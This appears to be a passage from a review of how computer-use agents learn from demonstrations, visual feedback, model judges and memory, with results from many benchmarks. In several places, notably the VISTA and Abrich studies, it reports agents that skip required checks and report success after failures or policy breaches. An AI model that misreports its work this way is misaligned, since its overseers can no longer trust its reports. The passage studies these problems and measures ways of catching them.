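However, an agent can't always tell what to do from the screen alone. In one Godot task, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed one copy of the character in one level of the game instead of the template behind all the copies. The two operations look almost the same, and the agent declared the task complete. When given a demonstration that showed someone opening the template, the agent changed the right object.

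Many workplace conventions don't appear on the screen. Suppose an employee saves every receipt to a shared folder before uploading it. The portal accepts receipts from anywhere, so nothing on the screen shows a reason for the extra step, and an agent that overrides the recording too readily could drop it. UI-Mate has no explicit rule for telling an outdated step from a deliberate one, and relies on the model's judgement.

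### What grouping adds

Tencent reports that a model that sees the whole demonstration at once can start following steps from later stages, but gives no figures. Xing, Lin and Lieberman measured the effect of grouping actions in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*. They gave the model Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 85 tasks in Google Slides under five conditions:

- no demonstration
- a flat list of actions
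- a flat list that labels each action by type
- actions grouped under subgoals
- grouped actions with the conditions and blanks described earlier

All four kinds of demonstration contained the same actions. The model attempted each task three times under each condition, and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

Demonstrations made no significant difference on the 42 precisely worded tasks, where the pass rate stayed between 85.7% and 88.1%. The other 43 tasks were worded vaguely, such as "add a Q&A slide at the end." The model passed 76.7% of these without a demonstration, 86.0% with either flat list and 90.7% with either grouped version. Adding conditions and blanks to the grouping brought no measurable improvement.

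The gain from 76.7% to 90.7% is statistically significant (p = 0.031). The evidence that grouping beats a flat list is much weaker, because their results differ on only two tasks. Both flat and grouped demonstrations helped the model pass the same six tasks it had failed without help. The flat list also made the model fail two tasks it had passed without help, and grouping prevented this. One of those two tasks was to make a title and subtitle consistent. The flat list mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle, and the model confused them.

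The model in this experiment wrote its whole plan at once, without seeing a live screen, so it had little chance to lose its place, which is the problem UI-Mate's pointer addresses. Grouping may matter more in a demonstration with hundreds of actions, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Strict success and partial progress

Tencent built OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 office tasks across 41 applications, to test longer work. Many of the applications are mock versions of real programs, so the test software can reset them and read their data. Sales and customer support account for 27 tasks, and human resources and finance for 17 each. All but one of the tasks need at least two applications. In one task, the agent selects a job candidate in a recruiting program, finds a free time in the calendar, emails an invitation and posts a notice in Slack.

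The automatic evaluators accept any route to the right final state, and each has between one and 13 checkpoints. Strict success means that the result meets every condition. Partial progress gives credit for the parts that are right:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

c_i is the score, from 0 to 1, on checkpoint i, and w_i is that checkpoint's weight. Suppose the calendar entry has a weight of 3, the invitation 2 and the Slack notice 1. An agent makes the right calendar entry, gets half of the invitation right and forgets the notice. Its partial progress is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 67%, but it has not achieved strict success.

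Partial progress and strict success can be far apart. The larger version of UI-Mate, working from instructions alone, reached 76.9% partial progress on the 100 tasks and 41.0% strict success. It often left out something near the end, such as a field or a final notification. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in Tencent's comparison, reached 87.7% and 71.0%. An employer can't assume that 77% progress saves 77% of the labour, because somebody still has to find what is missing.

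Both scores depend on the evaluators being right. Tencent tested each evaluator on an untouched starting state, which had to score 0, and on a correct result, which had to score 1. It also tried results with deliberate mistakes, such as wrong values and unrequested actions. A language model audited a separate set of evaluators, which Tencent had generated for training, and found that about 18% didn't match their instructions, even after an automatic check. The most common fault was being too strict.

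### One demonstration on 33 office tasks

For the main test of demonstrations, Tencent selected 33 OSWorkerBench tasks that each involve three to five applications. The larger version of UI-Mate did every task three times with a demonstration and three times without. The instruction, starting state, step limit and evaluator stayed the same. The table also shows two smaller tests, each with five runs per task.

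| Test | Source of the demonstration | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks, strict success | Stronger agent | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 33 office tasks, partial progress | Stronger agent | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| 30 OSWorld tasks, average score | Stronger agent | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 long tasks, mostly in Godot, average score | People | 76.8% | 81.2% |

The strict success rates on the office tasks correspond to 17 and 35 complete successes in 99 runs. Partial progress improved on 28 of the 33 tasks, fell on four and stayed the same on one.

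Much of the gain came from agents no longer stopping too early. One task was to classify six emails from potential customers and then, for each promising one, update Salesforce, create calendar events and post messages in Slack. Without a demonstration, the agent classified all six correctly but dealt with only one of the two "Hot" leads before declaring the task complete. The demonstration showed the agent that it had to repeat the same steps for each qualifying lead, without revealing which leads qualified, and average progress on the task rose from 53% to 98%. Across all 33 tasks, the average attempt grew from 173 steps to 216.

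The agent was still unreliable with demonstrations. Five tasks had a perfect average over their three runs, up from one, but the other 20 of the 35 complete successes were on tasks that the agent also failed at least once. The task that had a perfect average without a demonstration fell to 82% with one. On another task, partial progress dropped from 53% to 18%.

Tencent chose the 30 OSWorld tasks because UI-Mate had failed them without a demonstration and a stronger agent could do them, which left more room for improvement than usual. Demonstrations made the results on these tasks more consistent, reducing the number whose score varied substantially between runs from 13 to eight. Four tasks went from failure in all five runs to success in all five, and one did the reverse. According to the *UI-Mate* paper, a demonstration can do harm when the agent misapplies it or when it conflicts with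 the current screen.

### What the test leaves open

A stronger agent produced the demonstrations for the 33 office tasks by doing the same tasks, and human annotators then removed its detours and filled in anything unfinished. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker agent can follow a clean worked example of the task it has been given, but not that it can apply the procedure to a different case. An employer with access to the stronger agent could give it the job instead, unless the weaker one is cheaper or has to run on the company's own machines.

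People recorded the demonstrations for the ten long tasks, again showing the same tasks that the agent had to do. The agent also received relevant online tutorials. Average scores rose by only 4.4 percentage points. The agent improved on four tasks, did slightly worse on three and already had perfect scores on the other three. These tasks were different from the office ones, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that human recordings teach less well.

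OSWorkerBench also contains 45 human recordings of tasks that are related to the target task but differ in names, values and starting states. This is much closer to how a workplace would use a demonstration, but Tencent has only run a pilot on ten of the tasks and has not evaluated the recordings systematically. In the pilot, the demonstrations helped on balance when the team repeated the recorded segment to match the number of items in the new task. For example, if the recording dealt with two customers and the new task had five, the guidance would need five copies of the segment. Tencent considered these results too unstable for a main finding. *Work2Skill* found gains on changed tasks within the same application, but its agents used general written skills and did not follow a recording step by step.

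### Following one recording strictly

In *Instruction Agent*, Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025) describe an agent developed at Microsoft that follows a single human demonstration in order, without planning its own route. They argue that this suits tasks where the exact route matters. For example, a user may have to place an order in Firefox because that browser has the right login.

A model first writes an instruction for each recorded action, including where the control is and what the action should do. For example, it might tell the agent to click the Start icon to open the Start menu. During the task, one model finds the control on the live screen and another writes the code that operates it. A verifier model then compares screenshots from before and after to check whether the step worked. If it didn't, a backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen, perhaps by closing a pop-up, and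 then repeats the step. After a few unsuccessful attempts, the agent gives up or asks a person for help.

These checks matter because small failure rates add up. One of the published examples, which saves researchers' home pages as bookmarks, has 21 steps. If each step independently had a 98% chance of success, the agent would complete the task about 65% of the time (0.98²¹). If the verifier also caught every failure and the agent always got one clean retry, each step would succeed 99.96% of the time (1 − 0.02²) and the whole task about 99% of the time.

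Real verifiers miss subtle changes on the screen, and some mistakes are too severe for the backtracker to undo. In the log of the bookmark task, the verifier also skips the step where the agent types text, so it would not catch a wrong value there.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 20 tasks, drawn at random from 130 OSWorld tasks that three leading agents had failed in 2025. It completed 12, compared with nine without the backtracker and eight with neither the backtracker nor the verifier. They didn't run the same agent without a demonstration, so the result doesn't show how much the demonstration helped. The three other agents scored zero because the researchers had selected tasks those agents failed.

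Following the instructions strictly also ties the agent to the details of the recording. The bookmark instructions name the researchers whose pages the agent should open, so somebody would have to edit the instructions to save different people's pages.

### Finding a tutorial during the task

All of these methods need someone, or another agent, to demonstrate the task. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tutorials already on YouTube. The agent turns the task into search queries and collects up to 50 videos for each. It keeps only English videos shorter than ten minutes, and models then discard any that don't show relevant work in the right program.

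A YouTube video has no log of clicks, so a model infers the actions from changes on the screen. It then looks for short sequences that accomplish something useful on their own, such as searching a spreadsheet with "Find All." The method considers every sequence of two or more consecutive actions. A video with 20 actions has 190 of them, so the preparation takes a lot of computation. During the task, the agent uses at most one sequence at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the current sequence still fits the screen. If not, it chooses another or continues without one.

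With GPT-5 mini as the model, success on OSWorld rose from 41.0% to 43.1%. The system found suitable videos for 211 of the 361 tasks. On those 211, success rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, or about seven more tasks. The researchers also tried other ways of using tutorials on the same tasks:

| Guidance | Success on the 211 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Selected sequences with screenshots | 50.3% |
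| Selected sequences without screenshots | 45.6% |
| One whole video, always present | 45.8% |
| Video transcripts only | 46.7% |
| Written tutorials from the web | 44.0% |

The differences are small, and a newer model might need the tutorials less. Still, giving the agent the whole video was no better than giving it nothing, which supports Tencent's choice to show only the current subtask in detail. The drop without screenshots suggests that the pictures contain information the text leaves out.

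Liu and colleagues also tested the method on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, where success rose from 47.3% to 51.5%. The largest gain was on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, from 33.9% to 44.1%. Instead of YouTube videos, this test used videos that other researchers had recorded to cover the skills WebArena requires. A company might similarly record training videos for its own systems, since YouTube can teach an agent how to fill blank cells in a spreadsheet but not which budget that company uses for client dinners.

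## Correcting work by looking at it

An agent can follow a good demonstration and still produce a table that runs off the page, so the agent itself, a person or another model has to look at the result and provide visual feedback.

| Who looks | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | A picture of its own result, plus a request or reference to compare it with | Revised work | The agent doesn't look, sees too little detail or misses the difference |
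| A person | The screen, with marks, pointing or spoken comments | An instruction tied to a place on the screen | The mark is ambiguous, or the person hasn't noticed the error |
| Another model | The task, screenshots and often a list of the actions | A verdict, a score or a diagnosis | The model accepts bad work or rejects good work |

A correction made this way may last only as long as the task. The survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such adaptation within a task from changes to the model or its harness that carry over to later tasks.

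### Rendering, comparing and revising

An agent that makes a web page or a slide often works on the code behind it, which can be valid and still place a heading on top of a photograph. To catch such errors, the agent has to render its work, turning the code into the picture a user would see. It compares the picture with the request or a reference, revises the code and renders again, until it finds no more differences or runs out of steps.

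*AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of this cycle on 124 real web pages. An agent received a video of each page's opening animation, averaging about six seconds, and the page's images and icons. It had to write a page that looked and moved the same. Four measures compare the appearance of still frames, and four compare the moving parts, including their position and velocity.

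Zhang, Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, in three settings. In the first, Codex had the video and could process it in any way. It often shrank several frames onto one contact sheet and relied on that. In the second, they told it to open each of those frames at full size as well. In the third, they also gave it a tool for recording its own page, so that it could compare the two videos and revise.

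| Setting | Appearance scores | Motion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | Starting point | Starting point |
| Full-size frames added | 7.3% to 22.0% higher | 11.6% to 15.6% higher |
| View of its own page also added | Between 0.3% lower and 2.5% higher than in the row above | 4.0% to 7.0% higher than in the row above |

These are relative changes. For scale, when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each page in a single pass without the Codex software, it scored between 0.56 and 0.79 out of 1 on the appearance measures and between 0.23 and 0.36 on motion. Codex with only the video scored lower than single-pass GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the eight measures. With both additions, Codex beat the single-pass scores of the newer GPT-6 Sol on all eight measures and of Claude Fable 5.1 on six.

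Looking closely at the target helped more than looking at the result. An agent that has misread the target will check its page against that misreading. Seeing its own page mainly improved motion, probably because timing errors are hard to find in code. For example, photos that should fade in one after another may all appear at once. The researchers wrote the instruction about frames after reading Codex's logs from this same test, so the gains might be smaller on other work. They also never tested the recording tool without the full-size frames.

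Most office tasks come with a written request and no reference video, so the agent has to work out what the result should look like. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 140 written descriptions of games to build in Godot. The agents could run a game and take screenshots while working on it. A judge model then scored recordings of the finished game.

The number of times an agent inspects the rendered screen is a poor predictor of the quality of its work. Kimi-K2.6 inspected the screen 21.4 times per task on average and scored 30.7%, while Opus 4.7 inspected it 13.9 times and had the highest score, 41.5%. GPT-5.5 inspected it only 1.9 times and scored 39.5%. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show that looking is useless. In one strategy game, for example, Kimi detected that the units were out of line with the grid and that the selected unit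 had no highlight, and it adjusted the layout.

All three models did best on the games' basic mechanics, scoring 40% to 55%. They scored only 28% to 39% on depth of content and on art and presentation. An agent can spot a misplaced unit in a screenshot, but it has to go back to the request to notice missing content, such as a level. Newer models would probably score higher in all these areas.

Agents also skip checks they have been told to make. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 coding-agent systems build working applications from design mock-ups. In 44.5% of runs the agent never opened the design screenshots, and in 73.0% it left out the self-audit that the instructions required. In 8.3% it reported success after a check had failed. The harness could enforce some of these checks, for instance by refusing a final answer until the agent has opened the screenshots.

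Another approach replaces comparison by eye with a list of differences. *LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the target screenshot into a structured description of the page's elements, their attributes and their layout. It extracts the same kind of description from the browser displaying the agent's page, lists the differences and links them to the code. A user can edit the target description, and the same loop then updates the page to match. Xiao and colleagues report that this approach improves repeated repairs. However, if the model misreads the target at the start, the agent will follow the mistaken description and build the wrong page.

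### Pointing at what is wrong

Circling an item on the screen is quicker than describing it in writing, and the circle is harder to misunderstand. Without it, a person reviewing a report might have to write something like "move up the second total in the right-hand column of the third table."

*Inkitiate* (2026) studied people who directed an agent by writing and drawing on a shared canvas. Of their requests, 97.8% contained handwriting, 39.2% contained marks that pointed to or enclosed something, and 6.1% used lines to connect items. The marks mostly supplemented words. In one request about an itinerary, for example, a sentence described the change and a circle showed where to make it.

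A mark without words can be ambiguous. In *Code Shaping* (2025), programmers drew on top of their code to show the changes they wanted. Some used an arrow to show the order of operations, some to refer to data, and others to show where an edit should go. The researchers then added brushes with fixed meanings, such as "replace", and had the system display how it interpreted each group of marks.

Users can also give this kind of comment in a narrated recording. Atlassian offers "video prompts" in Loom, its screen-recording product, as a beta for some business customers. The user records the screen and talks through what should change. Loom combines the transcript, clicks, visited links and still images into a written action plan, which the user can give to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools turn recordings of how to do a task into skills, whereas a Loom recording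 can just show what needs fixing. Atlassian promises "zero ambiguity" but gives no measurements. The agent would still have to guess what to enlarge if the user said "make this bigger" without clicking on anything.

There is little controlled evidence that marks or narration work better than text. The counts in *Inkitiate* describe what people drew and can't show whether typed requests would have produced worse results. The closest measurement is in *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026), where coding agents retried web-development tasks they had failed. Retries succeeded 54.5% of the time with feedback from human testers, and 45.1% of the time in a separate run where the agent received only the error messages from automatic tests. This suggests that human feedback helps more than error messages alone, but the two figures come from different sets of retries and don't isolate the effect of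 pointing. A person also has to see an error before marking it, and people can overlook even a mismatch between an agent's log and the screen.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When a long task fails, the last screenshot shows the failure, but the cause may lie many steps earlier. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a debugger that looks for the cause. It receives the task, an index of the steps and the point where the run ended in failure. It then requests particular steps and, for each one, gets the action, the agent's reasoning and the screenshots from just before and after.

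The debugger works backwards through the agent's steps, deciding at each one whether the agent made a new mistake or was only affected by an earlier one. It then reports the earliest new mistake, giving the step number, the type of error, the evidence and what the agent should have done. For the new attempt, the software replays the original actions up to the step before the mistake, and the agent continues from there with the diagnosis in its instructions.

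To test the debugger, human annotators found the causes of 204 failed runs on OSWorld, the test of desktop and web tasks. Two annotators working separately chose the same step 85.8% of the time. More than half of the failures (110) came from faulty reasoning or control, such as dropping a requirement. Misreading the screen caused 36, and clicking or typing in the wrong place caused 25.

On 144 of these runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the debugger used Gemini 2.5 Pro and found the exact step in 29.2% of cases. The same model found it in 20.8% when it read the whole record in one go. The debugger came within two steps in 47.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then retried the 144 tasks:

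| What the agent received for the retry | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Only the history of the failed run | 13.9% |
| Its own diagnosis | 15.3% |
| Automatic diagnosis, restarting where the debugger chose | 28.5% |
| Automatic diagnosis and a memory of earlier failures, restarting where people chose | 29.9% |
| Human diagnosis, restarting where people chose | 31.9% |

The fully automatic version raised the number of successful tasks from 20 to 41. That is surprising, because the debugger usually identifies the wrong step. A rough location may be enough, since an agent that restarts slightly early can still avoid the mistake. The form of the instructions may also have helped, because it differed between the retries too. In a second experiment, every retry continued from the end of the failed run. Success rose from 12.5% with only the history to 21.5% with the automatic diagnosis, and to 25.7%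 when the agent also had the memory. The gain in this cleaner comparison is smaller but still substantial.

In both experiments, OSWorld's automatic evaluator had already picked out the failed runs, whereas an office would first have to discover that the work was wrong. Going back to an earlier step is easy on a test computer, but an agent can't take back an invoice it has emailed to a customer.

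A diagnosis can also make a coding agent's results worse. In *WatchPoint*, a model writes a script that opens the faulty page, clicks on things and reads exact properties, such as a layout setting that is "wrap" when the test expects "wrap-reverse". These readings go straight to the coding agent. With MiniMax M2.7 as the coding agent, 38 of 66 retries succeeded. With the stronger GLM-5, the share of tasks completed within two attempts fell from 44.5% to 37.7% when the diagnoses were added. In an earlier version, a model interpreted the readings first. On one project, that model invented a page title and server errors, and the number of tasks the agent got right at the first attempt dropped from 11 of 20 to four. Totals can vary widely in this test because two failures on one task end the whole project, but Yang and colleagues concluded that diagnoses should go only to agents that struggle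 without them.

### How often model judges are right

A judge model usually receives the request and some screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means passing a failed run, and false rejection means failing a successful one. The false acceptance rate is

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{failed runs that the judge accepts}}{\text{all failed runs}}.$$

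*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and judging method on 931 runs of phone tasks. The judges matched the final human labels in 76% to 91% of cases. Pairs of human annotators had agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges did about as well as could be expected.

Judges that saw 48 screenshots were 2.4 to 7.0 points more accurate than judges that saw only the last one. But results were about four points worse with 192 tiny screenshots than with 12 larger ones that had the same total number of pixels. Codex had a similar problem with its contact sheets.

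Judges also make different kinds of errors. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges rejected, while with a Qwen model, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted. In one of these failures, the task was to find the nearest parking lot, and the judges accepted one without checking whether it was the nearest. Asking for confidence ratings didn't help, because the judges gave high ratings to at least 95% of their verdicts.

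*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), compares their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older methods. The table gives results on 106 web runs that outside annotators labelled.

| Method and model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
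| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

Newer models made the older methods stricter but didn't close the gap. The Universal Verifier writes its success criteria from the request alone, before it sees the run. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, writes down what they show and scores the run against that evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026) supports separating reading the screenshots from judging the run. Its judges agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when working from raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% when another step had first extracted the evidence.

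This strictness means that a lot of good work gets rejected. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 80 right. At the rates in the table, WebJudge with o4-mini would accept about 70 correct results and eight wrong ones. The Universal Verifier would accept 55 correct results and only about two wrong ones, but someone would have to recheck the 25 correct results it rejected.

Some judges do much better. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators rescored runs from 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of 480 runs the judge had accepted, 475 were fully successful and the other five partly successful. Of 480 it had rejected, 25 were fully successful. Because judges differ this much, an employer would have to test one on the employer's own tasks before trusting it. Checking that a judge repeats its scores is not enough, because a consistent judge can still differ from people. The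 judge in *GameCraft-Bench* gave almost identical scores over ten runs on the same evidence, but in a small comparison it averaged 26.0% where people gave 22.7%.

Automatic evaluators that inspect the final state tend to err by being too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of OSWorld's test scripts in which people found no failures among the runs the scripts had accepted, while two annotators agreed that 34 of the rejected runs were valid. In one case the agent had added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

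### What a screenshot can't show

One of the phone tasks was to create a note with a given name and text. The judges saw the right name and text in the editor and accepted the run. The agent had never saved the note, so the file didn't exist.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, gives a formal account of this problem. Let Y be 1 if the task is really complete and 0 if it isn't. Let O be a screenshot and S what is visible in the active part of the screen. If completion depends on something that is not visible there, such as an unopened tab or a record in a database, then

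$$I(Y; O \mid S) = 0.$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is zero, so given the visible content, the screenshot adds no information about whether the task is complete. Suppose 100 expense claims look identical on the screen, but the portal has failed to store ten of them. A judge that sees only that screen can't tell the ten from the other 90, however good its model is. The result doesn't apply when the screen shows the difference, for example with a "Saved" message or a confirmation number.

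A series of screenshots can help a judge check an agent's work, but it doesn't always show the outcome. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a judge agreed closely with people overall but accepted some failures because an action seemed to have worked while another window covered the real result. Judges can also reject correct work when the screenshots don't show the result. In another phone task, the agent correctly added songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, and the judges marked the task as failed.

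The remedy is for the agent or judge to read the result back by reopening the record, looking at it from a separate session or querying the database. The checker in *ComponentBench* (2026) works on this principle. In one task, the agent has to filter a table of invoices for late payments in euros, and the checker doesn't count the right selections until the agent has pressed that table's Apply button.

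A judge that can query the computer may still rely on the screenshot alone. In one example from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), the task was to play a video in full screen. The judge concluded from the playback controls in the screenshot that the video was not in full screen, and never checked the window size. UI-Mate's agent has a similar weakness when it decides from a screenshot that a subtask is complete.

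Abrich, whose company OpenAdapt.AI develops automation software, also argues against having a model judge every step. If the judge wrongly objects to a good step with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, checking all 25 steps of a task gives a 72% chance of at least one. Most steps only navigate, and usually between one and three save, send or submit something. If there are two such steps, checking only those would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 10% and still cover every change to the stored records, provided the software recognises which steps make changes.

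Abrich built a tool that does this and tested it on 52 runs of healthcare administration tasks. Without the tool, 61.5% of the runs ended with the agent reporting success even though the result was wrong or it had broken a policy. With the tool, that fell to 1.9%. But the agent also finished fewer runs correctly on its own, 11.5% instead of 38.5%, because the tool stopped 45 of the 52 and asked for a person. On 16 runs in business software, wrongly reported successes fell from five to none and correct completions rose from 11 to 13, though that is too few runs to prove much.

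Abrich lists unwritten clinic rules among the things the tool can't check. Similarly, reopening an expense claim can confirm that the portal stored a client dinner under travel, but it can't reveal that the finance team wanted it under the project.

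## Learning from verdicts and corrections after each task

When an agent records a client dinner as a travel expense, a reviewer may give only a verdict that the entry is wrong, or may provide the full correction. Either one helps the agent with the next expense claim only if it is saved in a memory or used to update the model's weights.

A memory is easier to control than a model's weights. A person can read, edit or delete an entry, and the agent can use a new entry on its next task. If the company changes the weights instead, the agent behaves differently without looking anything up. Retraining requires powerful hardware and a model the company can retrain, and nobody can go into the weights afterwards and delete a bad lesson.

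### From feedback to a stored rule

In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested memory with both kinds of feedback. Their agent handled customer requests at a simulated bank and used Spark, a memory system from their own company, The Memory Company.

In an invented example of how a correction becomes a rule, a customer has left a bank card in a taxi abroad and won't be home for two weeks. The agent cancels the card and has a new one sent to the customer's home, but the bank's procedure is to freeze the card and send an emergency card to the hotel.

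1. After the conversation, an automatic evaluator compares the bank's database with the correct final state, finds a mismatch and returns a verdict of failure.
2. The agent also receives the correct list of actions and a comparison with what it actually did.
3. The agent looks back over the conversation and writes a rule: "WHEN a customer has lost a card abroad and will not be home soon, THEN freeze the card and send an emergency card to the customer's current address."
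4. A program checks the rule against the correct actions and refuses to save it if a decisive detail is missing.
5. When another customer reports a card lost abroad, the agent searches the memory and finds the rule. It must then follow the rule or explain why it doesn't apply.

Such a rule covers one decision, so it is much shorter than a skill written from a recording. The WHEN part has to describe something the agent can observe, such as what the customer asked for or refused. If two similar situations need different actions, the agent merges them into one rule with two branches. For example, the agent might send an emergency card to the customer's hotel, or order an ordinary replacement if the customer is flying home the next day.

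The agent can't save anything to memory during a conversation, so its confident mistakes stay out of memory until the feedback arrives. At the start of each conversation, the harness reminds the agent to search but never inserts a rule itself, so a correct rule is useless if the agent searches for the wrong thing.

### Why a failure alone gives only a warning

After a success, the agent needs only the verdict to know that its actions led to the right result, so it can save the decisive ones as a rule. After a failure with no correction, Tablan and colleagues let it save only a warning, such as "WHEN a customer has lost a card abroad, do NOT cancel it and order a new one to the home address." They instruct the agent not to guess what it should have done.

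The lost-card task involves three choices (freeze or cancel the card, send an emergency or standard replacement, and deliver it to the hotel or home), which make eight combinations. Only one is right. A failure verdict rules out one combination and leaves seven, while a correction identifies the right one. An agent that tried combinations at random without repeating any would need 4.5 attempts on average. Real agents guess better than chance, but they still learn far less from a failed attempt than from a correction.

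The warning may also be about the wrong thing. If the bank wanted the card cancelled and only the address was wrong, the agent has still stored advice against cancelling. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied logs of GPT-3.5 agents that wrote a free-form reflection after each failed attempt at a simulated household task. In 16 of the 50 cases that needed at least one reflection, the agent kept writing nearly the same thing, and none of the 121 reflections in those cases mentioned the right object. One agent that had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave.

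Agents got stuck in this way on 17% of programming problems, where a failed test shows which case went wrong, compared with 32% to 82% of tasks in three areas where they received only pass-or-fail verdicts. When Dixit and colleagues had a program extract the failed actions from the log, 86% of the reflections on the household tasks mentioned the right object. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and GPT-4o mini named the right object every time without such help. But GPT-4o mini still solved only two of the 16 tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 with no memory, so a better diagnosis doesn't make up for a missing ability.

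### What the bank's agent learned

Tablan and colleagues used 97 tasks from the banking section of τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Another AI model played the customers. In each condition, the agent attempted all 97 tasks in four successive rounds, making 388 conversations. In the conditions with memory, the agent started with an empty memory and kept adding to it. In every condition, including the one with no memory, it could search about 700 documents on the bank's policies.

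| Model and measure | No memory | Verdicts | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, average success | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, average success | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once | 40 | Not tested | 62 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2). Corrections raised it to 2.6 times the baseline, a gain of 10.6 points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7). The evidence is much stronger for corrections, whose interval lies further from zero.

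The timing of the improvement suggests that the stored rules caused it. In the first round, Mistral Large solved about the same number of tasks in all three conditions: six without memory, five with verdicts and nine with corrections. By the fourth round, it was solving 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. The memory conditions also had longer instructions, but those were already there in the first round, when they made little difference.

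Corrections mostly helped with tasks that the agent couldn't do before. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts. Verdicts were better at preserving what the agent could already do. After solving a task in one round, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. The tasks it solved with corrections were probably harder, so it was more likely to fail them again.

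However, even after up to three corrections per task, Mistral Large failed 74 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 49. Many of these tasks require a long series of correct decisions, and one rule per conversation may not cover them. When researchers in earlier work put the key policy documents directly into the agent's instructions, the best models still solved only about 40% of this test's tasks.

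The results look different on τ-bench's usual measure, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. A task with c successes in four attempts contributes

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{4}{k}.$$

All three Mistral Large conditions scored 3.1% on pass^4. A task that the agent fails once and then solves three times counts as 0.75 on pass^1 but as zero on pass^4. Pass^4 is a poor way to judge learning, because an agent that has learned from its first failure gets the same score as one that never solved the task. But a correction that arrives after the first attempt would not help an employer who needs that attempt to be right.

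### How far the rules carry

The experiment gave the agent the same 97 tasks four times, so it shows that memory helps when a situation comes back. Tablan and colleagues point out that the simulated customers worded things differently each time and that the rules also helped another model, which makes it unlikely that the agent had only stored answers. But late in the first round, when the memory held lessons from most of the earlier tasks, the agent did no better than without memory, so the lessons from one task evidently did little for the others. The researchers think this is because each task in the test depends on its own rule. Expense claims have more in common with one another, so rules learned from one claim might help more with others, though this test can't confirm it.

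The feedback was also perfect, because an evaluator that had the right answer produced every verdict and correction. Real feedback is sometimes late, missing or wrong. Each condition ran only once. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, although they have released their data and software.

*Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such gains. A larger model read the failures of a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, and wrote WHEN–THEN lessons for it. On 2,997 single decisions in online retail, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first, the small model got 70.3% right without the lessons and 80.9% with them. As a control, the larger model wrote notes without seeing any failures, tried them out and kept the ones that scored best. The small model got 76.8% right with those notes, so about 60% of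 the improvement didn't depend on seeing the failures.

In complete customer conversations, the benefit disappeared. The small model succeeded 82.9% of the time without the lessons and 81.6% with them, even though it followed them. It stopped changing the items in an order before changing the address, a mistake it had made in six conversations. An agent that already succeeds 83% of the time probably has little left to learn from short rules, whereas the banking agents still had to learn most of the bank's procedures. Mitra and Saluja tested 12 lessons individually and rejected four that pushed the agent to ask or confirm again, because each made some decisions worse.

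### Training on one judgement per task

Changing an agent's weights normally takes many graded attempts at the same task, but a manager who has just read one draft of a report won't grade seven more. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, released in November, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents without repeated grading. They built a testbed called DEAL, where tasks arrive one after another and the agent gets one attempt and one judgement on each.

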